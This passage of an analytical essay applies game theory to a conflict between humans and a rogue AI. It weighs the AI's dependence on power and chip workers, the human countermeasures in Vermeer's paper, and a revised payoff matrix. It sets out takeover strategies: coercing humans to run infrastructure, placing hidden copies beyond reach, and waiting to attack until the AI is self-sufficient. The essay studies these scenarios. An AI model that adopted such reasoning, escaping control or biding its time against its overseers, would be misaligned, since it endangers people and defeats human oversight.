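### An attacker that needs its victims

The fourth capability on RAND's list most affects how much an AI would lose by attacking. In the pandemic scenario, the team thought the infrastructure that AI now relies on would almost certainly stop working once enough people had died. Data centers need electricity around the clock, and power stations need fuel, repairs and people to balance the grid. Chips also wear out, and the most advanced ones come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, which use machines that only one Dutch company makes.

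Saklakov's paper assumes that an AI runs safely forever after a takeover. In its model, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period, a takeover that meant giving up one period's reward was easily worthwhile. A calculation that is not in the paper gives a different result if the AI's power or hardware could fail for good in any later period. The takeover would then be worthwhile only if the risk of failure were below about 0.9 percent per period, slightly less than the risk of shutdown under human control.

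An AI in this position has to win without doing much damage. It could kill few people, keep the power companies and chip factories working, and force or pay humans to run them. If it succeeded, it could gain nearly as much as the attacker in Salib and Goldstein's matrix. But it would then have to keep watching billions of people who could sabotage its equipment. An attack that killed most people would remove that danger, but it would also remove the workforce.

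No one knows how long AI will depend on human workers. Robots that could maintain a power station would reduce that dependence, but an AI would also need robots that could repair other robots and build robot factories. Its existing chips could last for years. For example, if 5 percent failed each year and none were replaced, about 60 percent would still work after ten years. Electricity would be the more urgent problem, because a grid without workers might fail within days or weeks.

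The Existential Risk Observatory doubts that an AI would have to wait for capable robots, since it could persuade or hire humans to do the physical work. This is a good argument about the attack itself, but a weaker one about the years afterward if the attack is meant to leave no humans, because there would be no one left to do the work.

### What it would cost humans to strike

Before an AI has copied itself anywhere, its owner loses almost nothing by attacking it. The company deletes some files, gives up the system's work and installs a replacement. Once copies have spread around the world, humans would lose far more by attacking.

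*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. It considers only the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread or will soon spread worldwide and threatens both human well-being and the survival of the US government.

| Response | Likely effect on the AI | Harm to humans |
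|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Very uncertain, since buildings shield the equipment inside | Widespread loss of power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Slows its spread and coordination but does not remove it | Severe disruption of banking, public safety, industry and the military |
| Releasing specialized AI tools to fight it | Could take over its computers or delete it, but nobody has built such tools | Less direct damage, but the tools might escape control themselves |

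The first option would work poorly against its most important targets. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the strength of the pulse to a tenth, and large data centers may be similarly well protected. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 of them. The explosions would also look like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

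Vermeer also sets the condition that the pulse must hurt the AI's efforts more than it hurts human efforts to survive, which amounts to a comparison of payoffs. An AI that could restore itself from backups or had shielded robots might recover while humans had lost the computers and electricity they needed to fight it.

The internet is hard to switch off because its designers built it to survive the loss of any part. It has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, along with satellites and private lines. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but other routes would remain. Humans could also shut down the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that operate these servers have their headquarters in the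 United States. But stored copies would keep most of the system working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer observes that the naming system solves a human problem, so losing it might hurt humans more than the AI.

Vermeer considers AI tools more promising, though highly speculative. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A second kind would find the rogue AI and delete it. The second kind would have an advantage, since humans could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power. But restrictions strong enough to keep it under human control might also make it lose.

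The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that prevention and international planning therefore matter more. It leaves out deterrence, persuasion, and less damaging local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center. So it shows only that the options for acting alone and everywhere at once are bad, not that humans would have no good options.

Humans would also have to know whom they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because international responses would depend on it. A government that blamed a rival state for an AI's attack, or an AI for a rival state's attack, could suffer the full losses of a war against the wrong enemy.

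Planning a response with other countries in advance would reduce the damage it causes and the risk of a nuclear misunderstanding. It could also alarm an AI that learned of the plans, because humans could use any of Vermeer's three options against a peaceful AI as well as a rebellious one.

### Repricing the matrix

Salib and Goldstein cite Vermeer's paper when they predict that an AI's resistance would lead governments to try even harder to shut it down. The paper supports the prediction that governments would do this, but implies that the effort would leave humans far worse off than the matrix allows. In the matrix, humans who attack a peaceful AI lose nothing to it and get 5,000. That is believable for an AI that exists in one company's data center. Suppose instead that the AI had copies all over the world, and that an attack would destroy half of the 6,000 at stake and succeed half of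 the time, with the winner taking what was left. The attack would be worth 1,500 to humans on average, half of the 3,000 they would have in peace.

The AI's payoff depends on how it could attack. If it had an 80 percent chance of taking control while destroying only 1,000, its expected payoff would be 4,000. If it could win only by wrecking the power supply and destroying 4,500, it would get at most 1,500, even if victory were certain. If humans could no longer delete such a dependent AI without heavy losses, both sides would prefer peace to attacking a peaceful opponent.

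| Payoff | In the matrix | How it looks against the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack a peaceful AI that has not spread | 5,000 | About right |
| Humans attack a peaceful AI that has spread worldwide | 5,000 | Much too high |
| A dependent AI attacks peaceful humans | 5,000 | Too high, unless it can keep the workforce and power supply intact |
| A self-sufficient AI attacks peaceful humans | 5,000 | Unknown |
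| Both attack | 1,000 each | Unknown, and probably different for each side |
| Humans stay peaceful while the AI attacks | 0 | Too low if they could recover, but surviving is not enough |
| The AI stays peaceful while humans attack | 0 | Too low if it has hidden copies |

The payoffs for mutual attack are the hardest to judge. A war in which humans cut off electricity and communications while the AI tried to disable their defenses might leave both sides with much less than 1,000. A short war could leave the winner with more. The two sides would also value the damage differently. Losing hospitals and farms would be a disaster for humans but might matter to an AI only because its workers needed them.

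These payoffs would also change over time, mostly in the AI's favor. Humans could no longer attack with little loss to themselves once an AI had placed a copy beyond their reach, and the AI would lose less by attacking as machines took over the work of running power stations and making chips. Humans would therefore be most tempted to attack while they could still easily delete the AI. Once an AI had hidden a copy, it could stay peaceful until it no longer needed humans to keep the power on.
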